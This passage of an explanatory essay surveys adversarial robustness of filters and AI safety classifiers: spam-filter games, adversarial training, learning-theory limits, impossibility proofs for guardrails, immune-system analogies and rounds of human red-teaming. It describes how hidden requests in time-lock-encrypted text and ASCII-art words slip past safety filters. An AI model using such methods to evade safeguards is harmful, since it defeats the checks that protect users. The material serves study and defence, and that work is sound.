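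A filter that remembers the last two attacks stops a spammer who knows only disguises A and B. A spammer who also knows C can still get through every time, because C works while the filter blocks A and B, and A works again once the filter blocks B and C. The spammer now needs a third disguise, which may be hard to find, but the filter is still predictable.

If the filter picks its pair at random for each message, any attempt has a one-in-three chance of getting through, because each disguise is missing from exactly one of the three possible pairs. This holds even if the spammer knows exactly how the filter chooses. No filter with room for two can guarantee better, because the three blocking probabilities add up to 2, so at least one must be 2/3 or less.

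| What the filter blocks | Spammer's best reply | Share of attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| The last disguise seen | Alternate A and B | All |
| The last two seen | Rotate A, B and C | All |
| A random pair of the three | Anything | One in three |
| A and B, having forgotten C | C | All |

The last row shows why a filter that randomizes also needs an archive of old attacks. It can choose at random only among disguises it can still block. SpamAssassin lost some protection this way when its developers retired old rules.

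An even choice is best only if the three disguises are worth the same to the spammer. If a message disguised with C earns two units and one disguised with A or B earns one, the filter should leave C open 20 percent of the time, and A and B 40 percent each. The spammer then expects 0.4 units per attempt with any disguise. If the filter chose evenly, the spammer could expect about 0.67 units per attempt by using C.

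One in three is still a high success rate if spammers can keep trying without penalty. If the filter chooses a new pair for each message, a spammer who tries five times has about an 87 percent chance of getting through at least once. If it keeps the same pair all day, a spammer who tries each disguise once is certain to get through. Closing accounts after failed attempts and tracking senders' reputations therefore matter as much here as the choice of pair. The game also excludes the best possible result of retraining, a single rule that catches A, B and C without blocking more legitimate mail. A filter with that rule would not need to choose between pairs unless spammers invented a new disguise.

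### When the filter moves first

The random filter in this game commits to its odds in advance, and the spammer observes them and responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the filter as the leader and the spammer as the follower. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives the example of a ranger who predicts where elephants will be and commits to a patrol strategy based on that prediction. The poachers know the strategy and the elephants' true locations. The ranger's success depends on how the poachers respond, which is different from how accurate the prediction was.

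Brückner and Scheffer applied the idea to classifiers in 2011. As *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) describes their game, the learner commits to a model before it knows what the attacker will do with the data. In the repeated spam game each side answers the other's last move. Brückner and Scheffer's learner instead looks one move ahead:

choose θ to minimise C(θ, a\*(θ)), where a\*(θ) is the attack that suits the attacker best once the filter is θ

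θ stands for the filter's weights and C for its cost. A filter chosen this way might give less weight to the absence of a suspicious word, which a spammer can easily arrange, and more to something hard to fake. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of models that change the data they later receive, points out that moving first is an advantage and gives the leader a reason to predict how followers will respond.

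The advantage depends on knowing a lot about the attacker. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives* (2020), Brückner and Scheffer assume that the attacker knows the filter fully and that the filter's designer knows the attacker's costs and options perfectly. The computation is also hard because it has to find the attacker's best reply to every filter it considers, and Brückner and Scheffer used only simple kinds of model for which they could solve it. In 2012 they and a colleague studied a version in which both sides move at once.

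### Preparing for the worst change

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's costs can prepare for the most damaging attack instead. This is the idea behind adversarial training as Madry and colleagues set it out in 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. An input x, such as an image or a message, has the correct label y. The attacker adds a change δ from S, the set of allowed changes. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier is about the changed input, and "max" means the attacker uses the change that makes it most wrong. E is the average of this worst case over ordinary inputs, and "min" means choosing the weights θ that make that average smallest. In the game of three disguises, the filter chooses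 its odds, the spammer chooses the disguise most likely to get through, and the smallest maximum is a one in three chance of getting through.

In practice, for each training example, a program searches for a change that raises the loss a lot, then adjusts the weights to handle it. The search usually finds such a change, but it may miss the worst one.

The choice of S matters because it determines which attacks the filter trains against. For images, S commonly allows every pixel to change by a very small amount, which doesn't alter what the picture shows. Text has no equally natural choice, because changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, while a spammer can rewrite every word and still be selling the same pills. A filter trained on the wrong S learns to resist changes that real attackers don't intend to make.

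### What a filter can learn from being beaten

Low loss on training examples doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked when a program that knows which changes an attacker is allowed to make can learn a classifier that withstands them on new inputs. The answer depends on the family of rules the program learns from. The family's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, if each rule blocks every input that scores above some cut-off, the VC dimension is 1, because no rule can block the lower-scoring of two inputs and pass the higher-scoring one.

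Montasser and colleagues prove that robust learning is possible for every family with a finite VC dimension, but the learner may have to learn "improperly", by choosing a rule from outside the family, such as a majority vote among several of its rules. For any number of training examples, they construct a very simple family that contains a perfectly robust rule, but where every learner that stays inside the family has at least a one-in-seven chance of having a worst-case error above 1/8. Picking the rule with the smallest worst-case error on the training data, which adversarial training approximates, can fail in this way. The successful method can need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

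A spam filter seldom knows in advance which attacks are possible. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that has to find out by being attacked. The attacker knows the current filter and alters inputs to fool it. After each success, the filter receives the altered input with its correct label and updates itself, much as in a retraining loop. The paper proves that a suitable learner can be fooled only a limited number of times, however long the attacker keeps trying and whatever attacks are possible.

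Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules, one of which is always right, and the filter decides by majority vote among those that have not yet made a mistake. When an attack succeeds, at least half of the remaining rules must have voted for the wrong answer, and the filter discards them. That leaves at most 512 rules after one successful attack, 256 after two and one after ten. That last rule is always right, so no further attack can succeed. For families of rules of any size, the corresponding limit is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes an attacker can force the best possible learner to make.

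This limit is the closest the theory comes to supporting the common view that attacks strengthen a filter. It also counts legitimate inputs that the filter wrongly blocks, so the filter can't stay within it by blocking everything. But the limit depends on three assumptions that hold only partly for spam filters and safety classifiers.

One assumption is that the family of rules the filter chooses from contains a rule that withstands every attack the attacker can make. If spammers' tricks eventually leave the filter unable to tell some spam from legitimate mail, no such rule exists. The analysis leaves that case open.

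The filter must also learn the correct label after every successful attack. Email users report some spam, but a criminal who gets dangerous instructions out of an AI model won't report it. The theory assumes the filter updates after each successful attack, but a provider that retrains weekly may let the same trick through a million times before the next update.

Finally, the Littlestone dimension has to be finite, and in practice fairly small. With 1,024 possible cut-offs on a single score, some attacker can force about five successes against any learner, and the best learner never allows more than ten. If the cut-off can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, the number of successes has no limit, because the attacker can always choose a point between the highest score known to be legitimate and the lowest known to be spam, and the filter has to guess. This family of cut-offs still has a VC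 dimension of only 1, so it is easy to learn from random examples even though no filter can limit its errors under attack.

Montasser and colleagues also consider a developer who does all the attacking before release. Their simplest method resembles a retraining loop with a complete archive. A tester attacks each training example, and the program adds every successful attack to the archive, retrains the filter, and repeats the process until a full pass produces no successful attack. If the tester always finds an attack when one exists, the finished filter is robust on new inputs too. The researchers concede that such a tester is generally impossible to build, even for simple sets of attacks.

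With an imperfect tester, such as an ordinary red team, the guarantee covers only future attacks by that same tester, and only if the tester has learned nothing new in the meantime. A better attacker may succeed much more often. This limit is the theoretical counterpart of the difference between a static test and an adaptive attack. As of 2021, the researchers knew of no formal guarantee that common adversarial training would hold up on new inputs, even against the attack program used in training.

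### What no filter can do

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run on a computer. The paper calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program (no false negatives) and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones (no false positives). A guardrail can be sound by blocking everything or complete by blocking nothing, but the paper proves that no algorithm can be both, because it would have to decide correctly whether any given program is dangerous, which no algorithm can do. It also proves that a finite blacklist can't be sound, since there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

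The result rules out only a perfect filter. It allows a guardrail that blocks 99.99 percent of the dangerous programs people actually try, with very few false positives. A finite filter can also withstand an infinite number of attacks. A list of 1,000 forbidden messages is easy to get round, but a single rule that blocks any message containing a certain link covers infinitely many messages.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a broader and better-known claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. He argues that for any finite set of guardrails on an AI model, some prompt will defeat them. He adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical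 truth.

Chaitin's argument concerns strings of text so irregular that no program much shorter than the string can print them. Suppose a checker could prove, for some string, that every program that prints it is more than a billion bits long. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find this one and print the string. Writing the number one billion takes only about 30 bits, so this program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the proof. The checker can therefore never prove this of any string, although it is true of infinitely many.

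The proof in the appendix to Vassilev's preprint follows the same steps, with strings taken from the prompts that a policy blocks. The truth that the checker fails to prove is still about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block the prompt without proving it. No prompt can defeat a filter that blocks every prompt, so the broad claim also needs a requirement that legitimate prompts get through, which the theorem lacks. Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of every useful filter that anyone will build, and the attacks he lists make it plausible, but the proof doesn't seem to establish it.

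*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) does require the filter to pass innocent prompts. It proves that for some language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that takes a fixed amount of computing to open. Solving the puzzle means finding the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square it t times, one after another.

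As a small example, let n be 77, r be 2 and t be 10. Starting with 2, squaring ten times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 6 by 10 (each prime minus one) to get 60, divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate 2^4, which is 16. With enormous primes and a very large t, this shortcut lets the person who set the puzzle solve it almost immediately, while everyone else needs a long time.

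The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the solution to such a puzzle, and the result looks like random digits. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. The attacker uses the encrypted digits in place of that randomness to generate an ordinary-looking text with the request hidden in it. The target model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that has much less computing time than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the text from an innocent one.

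Retraining wouldn't help this filter, because no number of labelled examples would give it a pattern it could compute in time. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check a model's answers, even when the filter has more computing time than the model. These results depend on the cryptographic assumption that nobody can solve such puzzles quickly.

The weak point is the target model, which the researchers designed to decode and obey hidden requests. They concede that its behaviour is contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their theorem shows that filtering can't work for every possible model, which leaves open whether it can work for the models people use. The main result would also no longer apply if the developer gave the filter as much computing time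 as the model, or let it examine the model's internal workings.

Vassilev describes a cruder version that already exists, in which the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard symbols and explains to the model how to read it. The model can work out the word, but a filter that searches for the word itself will miss it. Unlike Ball and colleagues' encrypted request, the picture doesn't look like ordinary text, so a retrained filter could learn to recognise it, as filters learned to recognise Hotmail's encoding trick.

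### The price of finding a way through

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey impossibility theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* and conclude that those based on logical deduction rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. They also find that some theorems are too specific or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use. For a filter under attack, the theorems' most important omission is how much work an attacker must do, since an input that defeats the filter may exist but take a century to find.

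Ball and colleagues' attacker can produce a disguised prompt with about as much computing as an innocent one, but this depends on the model responding as the attacker needs. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, which he thinks leaves room for defenders. He argues that if defenders keep adding rules against newly discovered attacks, prompts that worked on the old version may fail on the new one, and attackers will have to search again.

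He therefore favours continuous updating. NIST's announcement of June 2026, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, gives his three recommendations. Red teams should constantly look for new attacks, developers should keep updating their guardrails against the attacks found, and organisations should be ready to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

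This is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. If each update blocked one trick and left a thousand equally easy ones, attackers would need hardly any more effort than before. Updates make attacks harder only if they block whole families of attacks, or if new tricks become harder to find as the easy ones run out. To find out whether attacks do get harder, researchers have to measure attackers' effort, as AISI did.

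### What image classifiers paid for robustness

Researchers have tested adversarial training most thoroughly on image classifiers, where the set of allowed changes is easy to define. They found early on that it tends to make a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. To see why, suppose a classifier can tell cats from dogs by ear shape, which is right 85 percent of the time, or by fine fur texture, which is right 95 percent of the time, but an attacker can reverse the texture signal with changes too small for people to notice. With ordinary training, the classifier relies on texture and gets 95 percent of ordinary images right, but almost none under attack. With adversarial training, it relies on ears and gets 85 percent right in both cases. It is therefore 10 points less accurate on ordinary images, even if no attacker ever appears.

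In a filter, part of that loss would be false positives. The loss isn't inevitable, since Dalvi and colleagues' adversary-aware filter blocked slightly fewer legitimate messages than the ordinary one. But they designed it to counter one precisely specified spammer. Preparing for every change in a large set usually means giving up evidence that is useful on ordinary inputs.

Robustness also carries over poorly to new images. Schmidt and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers trained against an attack program did noticeably worse against the same program on images outside their training set. Too little training data may be part of the reason. In a simplified statistical problem, they showed that ordinary learning needs a fixed number of examples, while robust learning needs a number that grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of measurements in each input.

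Tramèr and Boneh showed in 2019 that a classifier trained against one kind of change, such as a tiny change to every pixel, has no guarantee against another, such as a large change to a few pixels, and sometimes becomes more vulnerable to it. Montasser and colleagues suggest that a developer can in principle train against several kinds at once by running a separate attack program for each. But their guarantees for that method are strongest when a single rule can withstand all the attacks, and each new kind of attack makes such a rule less likely to exist. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, ranks models separately for different kinds of change and lists each model's accuracy on ordinary images next to its accuracy under attack.

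## How far does the comparison with an immune system hold?

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for changes that its developers chose in advance. An immune system can handle viruses that nobody specified beforehand, and it usually responds faster to one it has encountered before. Computer scientists have tried to copy it since the 1990s, and people who claim that attacks strengthen a filter often rely on the same comparison. Parts of the comparison hold up well, but the spam filters modelled on immune cells did slightly worse than ordinary ones, and immunology gives reasons to doubt that every exposure helps.

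### How a body learns to recognise a disease

Immune cells detect an intruder by its antigens, molecules (mostly proteins) that fit receptors on the immune cells' surface. Some of these receptors are antibodies, proteins that B cells, a type of white blood cell, carry and can later release to fight an infection. *Developing an Immunity to Spam* (Oda and White, 2003) gives rough figures of 10¹⁶ possible antigens and only 10⁸ types of antibody in the body at any one time. The body makes up the difference partly because binding is approximate, so one antibody can fit many similar antigens. It also keeps producing new cells, whose receptors come from random combinations of genes.

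Random receptors will sometimes fit the body's own proteins. T cells, another type of white blood cell, mature in the thymus, an organ where most of those that bind strongly to the body's own proteins die. This process, called negative selection, helps produce tolerance, the immune system's restraint towards its own body. Some dangerous cells survive it, so the body needs other safeguards. Abi-Haidar and Rocha describe two in *Adaptive Spam Detection Inspired by the Immune System*. B cells and T cells have to confirm each other's detections before an attack goes ahead, and regulatory T cells suppress other T cells that might attack the body. When the safeguards fail, immune cells attack healthy tissue, causing autoimmune disease.

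Once a B cell has bound to an intruder and received this confirmation, it multiplies, and its copies mutate their antibody genes far faster than normal. Many of the mutations make the antibodies fit the intruder less well, but the cells that bind best are the most likely to survive and multiply again. After several rounds, the antibodies fit much more tightly. Immunologists call this affinity maturation. Some of the resulting cells release antibodies, while others become memory cells, which can respond quickly if the same intruder returns years later.

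Affinity maturation and memory resemble a retraining loop because, like retraining, they use a real attack to improve the defence against it. They work within a single body and take weeks. The ability to do this evolved far more slowly, through the deaths of animals that lacked it.

### Detectors that know only what is normal

*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a program, modeled on negative selection, that detects changes to files, such as those a computer virus makes. In *Learning from the Immune System*, Somayaji calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. The program cuts the protected files into short strings, then generates random strings as detectors and discards any that match a protected string. If a remaining detector later matches a string in a file, the file has changed.

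Suppose a random detector has a 1 percent chance of matching any given string. The probability that 300 detectors all miss a changed string is then 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Two computers with independently generated detectors would both miss it about 0.24 percent of the time. Most of the computation goes into producing the detectors. If the files contain 500 strings, only about 0.7 percent of random candidates match none of them, so the program has to generate about 46,000 candidates to keep 300. With 1,000 strings, it needs about 7 million.

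The detectors in the first computer immune system learned only from normal files, so they could flag a virus that nobody had seen before. For the same reason, exposure to more viruses would not have made them better at detecting them.

### A spam filter made of lymphocytes

Oda and White's filter learns from attacks. Its detectors are text patterns that each match many versions of a phrase, and they are called lymphocytes after a type of white blood cell. The program builds them from a library of pattern fragments, many of them simplified from SpamAssassin's rules. It picks a fragment at random, then has a 50% chance of adding another.

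Each detector starts with a weight of 0. During training, it gains 5 points when it matches spam and loses 5 when it matches legitimate mail. In use, the filter's own verdicts change a weight by 1 point and a user's correction changes it by 10. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the detectors that match it, and the filter blocks messages that score above 10. Detectors whose weights stay close to 0 eventually expire, which makes room for new ones.

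After the filter was trained on more than 1,600 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, fewer than 100 of its original 1,000 detectors had a useful weight. It caught about 90 percent of spam and wrongly marked about 1 percent of the messages it scanned as spam. Oda and White compare the filter with Graham's word-counting filter, which was over 99 percent accurate on his own mail and used more than 23,000 words and other fragments.

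Oda and White, in *Increasing the Accuracy of a Spam-Detecting Artificial Immune System*, tried a different scoring rule on a public collection of mail. The new filter classified 90 percent of messages correctly, against 95 percent for SpamAssassin. Its advantage was that it needed less computation, with fewer than 200 working detectors against SpamAssassin's more than 700 rules.

The filter left out affinity maturation. A text pattern either matches a message or doesn't, so the program couldn't select for a better fit. This mattered in the second test, where 49 messages matched no detector. The filter adjusts only the detectors that match a message, so users could have reported those 49 repeatedly without changing any detector. Neither test included a spammer who adapted to the filter.

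### Cells that hold back other cells

Abi-Haidar and Rocha (2008), in *Adaptive Spam Detection Inspired by a Cross-Regulation Model of Immune Dynamics*, copied the regulatory T cells. For every word, their program keeps a number of virtual effector cells, E, which count towards spam, and virtual regulatory cells, R, which count towards legitimate mail. It takes up to 50 words from the start and end of a message and lets their cells meet in random pairs. Two effector cells that meet both multiply. If an effector cell meets a regulatory cell, only the regulatory cell multiplies. Each word then gets a score:

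(R − E) / √(R² + E²)

The program adds up the scores and classifies the message as spam if the total is 0 or less. A word that first appears in legitimate training mail starts with 12 regulatory and 6 effector cells, for a score of 0.45. A word that first appears after training starts with 5 regulatory and 6 effector cells, for a score of −0.13. With these starting values, a message with one familiar word and three new ones totals about 0.06 and passes, while a message with only new words goes to the spam folder.

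The familiar word also protects the new words more lastingly, because its regulatory cells stop the new words' effector cells from multiplying. This helps when a friend writes about a new subject. But a spammer could exploit it by surrounding a sales pitch with ordinary words, since the filter might learn to tolerate the pitch. This weakness is inferred from the design, and Abi-Haidar and Rocha did not test it.

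They tested the immune filter on the mailboxes of six employees of the energy company Enron, with spam added from other collections. On equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, its average F1 score was 0.90, against 0.92 for naive Bayes, a small but statistically significant difference. It did better than naive Bayes when the proportions changed. With 30 percent spam, it scored 0.91 and naive Bayes scored 0.86. With 70 percent spam, the two had the same F1 score, but the immune filter classified 83 percent of messages correctly, compared with 74 percent for naive Bayes.

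In a longer test on six mailboxes, however, the immune filter blocked between about 5 and 9 percent of legitimate mail, and naive Bayes blocked less in five of them. Neither filter got much worse over time, so the data contained little concept drift to adapt to. Shuffling the order of the messages also made little difference. Abi-Haidar and Rocha acknowledge that this weakens the case for a filter that adapts continuously.

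### Facebook's borrowed name

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes what may be the best-known system to carry the name. The system checked users' actions on Facebook in real time for phishing, fraud and spam. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, it handled more than 25 billion actions a day, with a peak of 650,000 a second, and could learn and act without approval from the 30 people who oversaw it. The name seems to describe the system's job rather than a biological process it copied. The system's scale shows that automatic learning from attacks was practical by 2011, though researchers did not then know how well such defences would handle automated accounts that imitate real users.

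### Breeding pictures to recognise a picture

*RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) copies affinity maturation more faithfully in an image classifier. For each picture to classify, the program finds the most similar training pictures, taking the same number from each class (cats, dogs, ships and so on). It copies these with small random changes and combines pairs from the same class pixel by pixel. The copies most similar to the input have the best chance of producing offspring. After several generations, the closest 5 percent vote on the class. The program can also save the closest 25 percent as memory for later inputs.

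The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. PGD is a common attack that improves its changes to a picture step by step.

| Classifier | Ordinary pictures | PGD attack | Attack on RAILS's search for similar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAILS | 82.0 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | 86.6 | 41.7 | 37.8 |
| Adversarially trained network | 87.3 | 32.6 | 34.2 |

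RAILS did better than both alternatives under attack. On ordinary pictures, however, its error rate was 18 percent, compared with about 13 percent for the network. The network also seems to have been a weak baseline, because it was trained on changes only half as large as those in the test.

The last column shows the closest the researchers came to an adaptive attack. This attack lowered RAILS's accuracy by a further 6.5 points, although it did slightly less damage to the network than PGD did. It targeted only the first step, the search for similar pictures, and not the breeding or voting. AutoAttack, a set of attacks that normally does more damage than PGD, did slightly less against RAILS. This can be a sign that the attacks didn't suit the defence, so an attacker who targeted the whole program might do much better.

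Affinity maturation accounted for only part of the result. When the researchers switched it off in a separate test on 2,000 pictures, accuracy under attack fell from 59.2 to 55.7 percent. Memory also helped a little. Adding 3,000 saved pictures to the training data for handwritten digits raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy under attack from 68.3 to 70.6 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. Both this paper and the first version of *RAILS* (2020) report that gain from a single round, so nobody knows whether further rounds would add to it.

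Wang and colleagues also compared RAILS with immune cells from mice and found that both learning curves rose, dipped and rose again. The mouse curve comes from five measurements over ten days, and similar curves are not evidence that the two systems give similar protection.

Researchers still design defences modelled on the immune system. In *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024) generate a separate "antibody" for each photograph to remove the attacker's changes. They also use adversarial training, which exposes the system to attacks in advance, and report better results than earlier defences. They found that methods relying on adversarial training alone often failed against kinds of change missing from the training data.

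### What carries over

Memory is the most obvious parallel, and most of these researchers draw it. But Oda and White explain that a filter also has to be able to unlearn, because a person's legitimate mail changes all the time, while the body's own proteins hardly change. Suppose a filter has learned that "inkjet cartridges" means spam, and its user then buys a printer and writes to a friend about cartridges. If the filter's memory were permanent, it would block the friend's reply. Yet a filter can't simply forget old attacks, since some later versions of SpamAssassin missed spam that early versions had caught.

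Oda and White also extend the comparison to diversity. Each copy of their filter generates its own detectors, so one copy may catch a message that another misses. The calculation for Forrest and colleagues' detectors shows how large the benefit can be if the copies are independent, but filters that train on the same messages will tend to share blind spots.

False positives are a filter's version of autoimmune disease. In *The Future of Internet Immune Systems* (2007), the writer Cory Doctorow compares the internet's growing defences to an immune system, too much of which "makes you break out in hives". He describes a hotel network that locked him out after five minutes because his video game was searching for other players, which resembled the start of an attack. It took him more than an hour on the phone to get back online. He complains that the blocking is automatic but people have to correct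 the mistakes by hand.

His example also shows that a filter's mistakes can harm someone other than its operator, as the hotel's mistake harmed its guest. A body that attacks itself suffers the damage, so natural selection has favored restraint. This suggests that a filter's operator is under less pressure than a body to develop tolerance, unless the people wrongly blocked complain or leave. The same risk arises when developers patch an AI safety classifier and it begins to refuse innocent requests.

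### Where the comparison breaks down

A virus mutates at random, and natural selection keeps whatever works. Oda and White concede that spam is different, because people design its "mutations" to get round existing defences. Stein and colleagues describe Facebook's attackers as well funded, with full-time skilled staff and control of hijacked accounts. Random mutation can still be effective. HIV, for example, mutates fast enough to evade the immune system within a single patient. But spammers can test their messages on their own accounts before sending them to targets, whereas a virus's failed mutations have to be tried on real hosts.

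Spammers gain more from practicing against a filter when everyone uses the same one. Suppose a message has a 1 percent chance of getting past a filter. If it is sent to a million people with independent filters, it reaches about 10,000 of them. If they all share one filter, it reaches either everybody or nobody, and a spammer can find out which with one test account. People's immune systems differ, partly because of inheritance and partly because of past infections, so a virus that gets past one person's immune system won't necessarily get past another's.

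Copying also helps the defender. An email provider can use the first few reports of a message to protect all its other users, whereas someone who recovers from measles can't pass their memory cells on to a neighbour. A large shared filter is easier for attackers to study than a population of immune systems, but it can learn from far fewer victims.

Filters also depend on people for their labels. A body gets some physical evidence that something is wrong, because infected tissue shows signs of damage and microbes carry molecules that animal cells don't. An email filter gets no such evidence, because a fraudulent message doesn't harm the server that delivers it. Oda and White let their filter learn from its own verdicts, but this can reinforce mistakes. After ten wrong verdicts on similar messages, a detector would need a user's correction just to return to its earlier weight. An attacker can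 do worse damage by supplying false reports, whereas no ordinary virus deliberately mislabels itself to millions of hosts.

The simple version of the comparison also ignores the individuals that die as a population becomes resistant. In 1950, Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control wild rabbits, and at first it killed nearly all the rabbits it infected. Researchers later tested rabbits against a stored, somewhat milder strain. It killed about 90 percent of rabbits from populations that had never been exposed to the virus, but only about a quarter of those whose ancestors had lived through seven epidemics. The population had become much more resistant, mainly because the rabbits without resistance had died.

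Epidemics can seem to have strengthened the survivors when they have only killed the more vulnerable. A developer with one filter can't rely on that kind of selection. Many filters could compete, with the worst going out of use, but every failure would have victims, such as people who lost their savings to a fraudulent message. This parallel is an inference from the biology, and it suggests counting those losses alongside any improvement in the filter.

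### When the first exposure shapes the next

Learning within one body has limits too. When a changed flu virus arrives, memory cells from an earlier infection respond quickly to the parts that have stayed the same, and can crowd out new cells that would fit the changed parts better. The American epidemiologist Thomas Francis named this "original antigenic sin" in 1960, after finding that people's flu antibodies tended to fit the strains from their childhood best. Immunologists now usually call it immune imprinting.

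Imprinting can help or hinder. Katelyn Gostic and colleagues found in 2016 that people's year of birth largely predicted which of two bird flu viruses, H5N1 or H7N9, would make them seriously ill. People born before 1968 had mostly been infected with relatives of H5N1 as children and had some protection against it, while those born later had mostly been infected with a relative of H7N9 and had some protection against that virus. The protection covered viruses they had never encountered in the same family, but not those in the other family. Concern about imprinting was one reason the World Health Organization advised manufacturers in 2023 to leave the original virus out of new COVID-19 vaccines.

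HIV vaccine researchers are trying to control the order of exposures. HIV varies so much that most antibodies against it stop only some strains. A minority of infected people eventually produce antibodies that block many strains, usually after years in which the virus and the antibodies change in response to each other. In 2015, Shenshen Wang, Arup Chakraborty and colleagues used simulations and mice to compare ways of presenting several variants of an HIV protein. Giving the variants one after another worked better than giving them all at once. In the mixture, a B cell that had adapted to one variant could meet a very different one next and die.

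Other researchers have designed a first dose that activates the rare B cells able to develop into broadly protective ones, with different doses to follow. In an early human trial published in 2022, 35 of 36 people who received the first dose produced the intended type of cell. The trial tested only this first step, not whether the vaccine prevents infection.

These immunologists were not writing about filters, so any lesson for filters is an inference. Their work suggests that the number of past attacks is a poor measure of how broad a defence has become, since breadth also depends on how the attacks differed and in what order they came. Research in computing gives some support to the point about variety. Simione and Nolfi describe robots that overfitted to an archive of similar opponents, and in other experiments the variety of automated attacks mattered more than their number.

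The order in which attacks arrive may be easier to deal with in a filter than in a body. If developers start again from the same base model each round, as with the guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, it should matter little which attack came first. If they keep adjusting the previous version instead, the filter is probably more like a person whose immune system still responds most strongly to the flu strains of their childhood.

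## What do repeated rounds of human attack do to a text classifier?

Developers can control a text classifier's exposure to attacks by paying people to attack it in rounds. In each round, the attackers write messages until the current classifier gets one wrong, and the developers retrain it on the messages it got wrong before the next round. Researchers call this dynamic adversarial data collection.

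Almost any classifier would improve with thousands of new, carefully labelled examples. To show that the attacks themselves helped, a study needs a comparison group that writes similar examples without trying to fool a classifier. Most of the studies below had one. The studies date from 2019 to 2022 and used BERT, a 2018 language model, or its close relatives. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the patterns matter more than the exact figures.

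### Fewer attacks get through

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a classifier trained to detect offensive messages, using more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Online workers earned a point for each offensive message that the classifier marked as safe, up to five points, with two tries for each point. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 successful attacks. A comparison group wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier.

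The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The original classifier would have passed about 83 percent of the messages they tried in the third round, while the retrained one passed about 19 percent, so the scores didn't fall simply because the workers got tired or ran out of ideas.

The workers also changed how they wrote. About 18 percent of the comparison group's messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6 percent of the successful attacks in the first round and 1.2 percent in the third. Attackers used more negation and more figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", which contain no offensive word.

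Training on early attacks gave some protection against later ones. A classifier trained on only the first 1,000 attacks had an F1 score of 32 percent on attacks from the third round, which is poor but higher than the 14 percent scored by a classifier trained on all 3,000 of the comparison group's messages.

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four larger rounds on hate speech. Twenty trained annotators produced 41,255 hateful and harmless entries. The first classifier they attacked was trained on 11 existing datasets. The share of entries that fooled the current classifier fell from 54.7 percent in the first round to 34.3, 27.8 and 27.7 percent in the next three.

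The flat end of that series could be a Red Queen effect, since the annotators were becoming more skilled and had begun to take ideas from real hate forums. Tests of successive classifiers on the fourth round's entries help to separate the two sides. These are the average F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries, with each round's data added to the training set without extra weight:

| Training data | F1 on fourth-round entries |
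|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 61% |
| Plus round 1 | 63% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 72% |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 74% |

The classifier was therefore still improving against attacks it had not seen, though most of the gain came from the second round. The third round may have contributed more than the table shows, because the annotators wrote the fourth-round entries against a classifier already trained on third-round entries.

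### What happened to harmless messages

The attackers in Dinan and colleagues' study supplied only offensive messages. The harmless ones came from conversations in which strangers discussed their hobbies, and are probably easy to tell from insults. The Wikipedia comments are a harder test of false positives. The figures below are calculated from the precision and recall Dinan and colleagues report, and are scaled to 1,000 offensive comments and the harmless ones posted alongside them.

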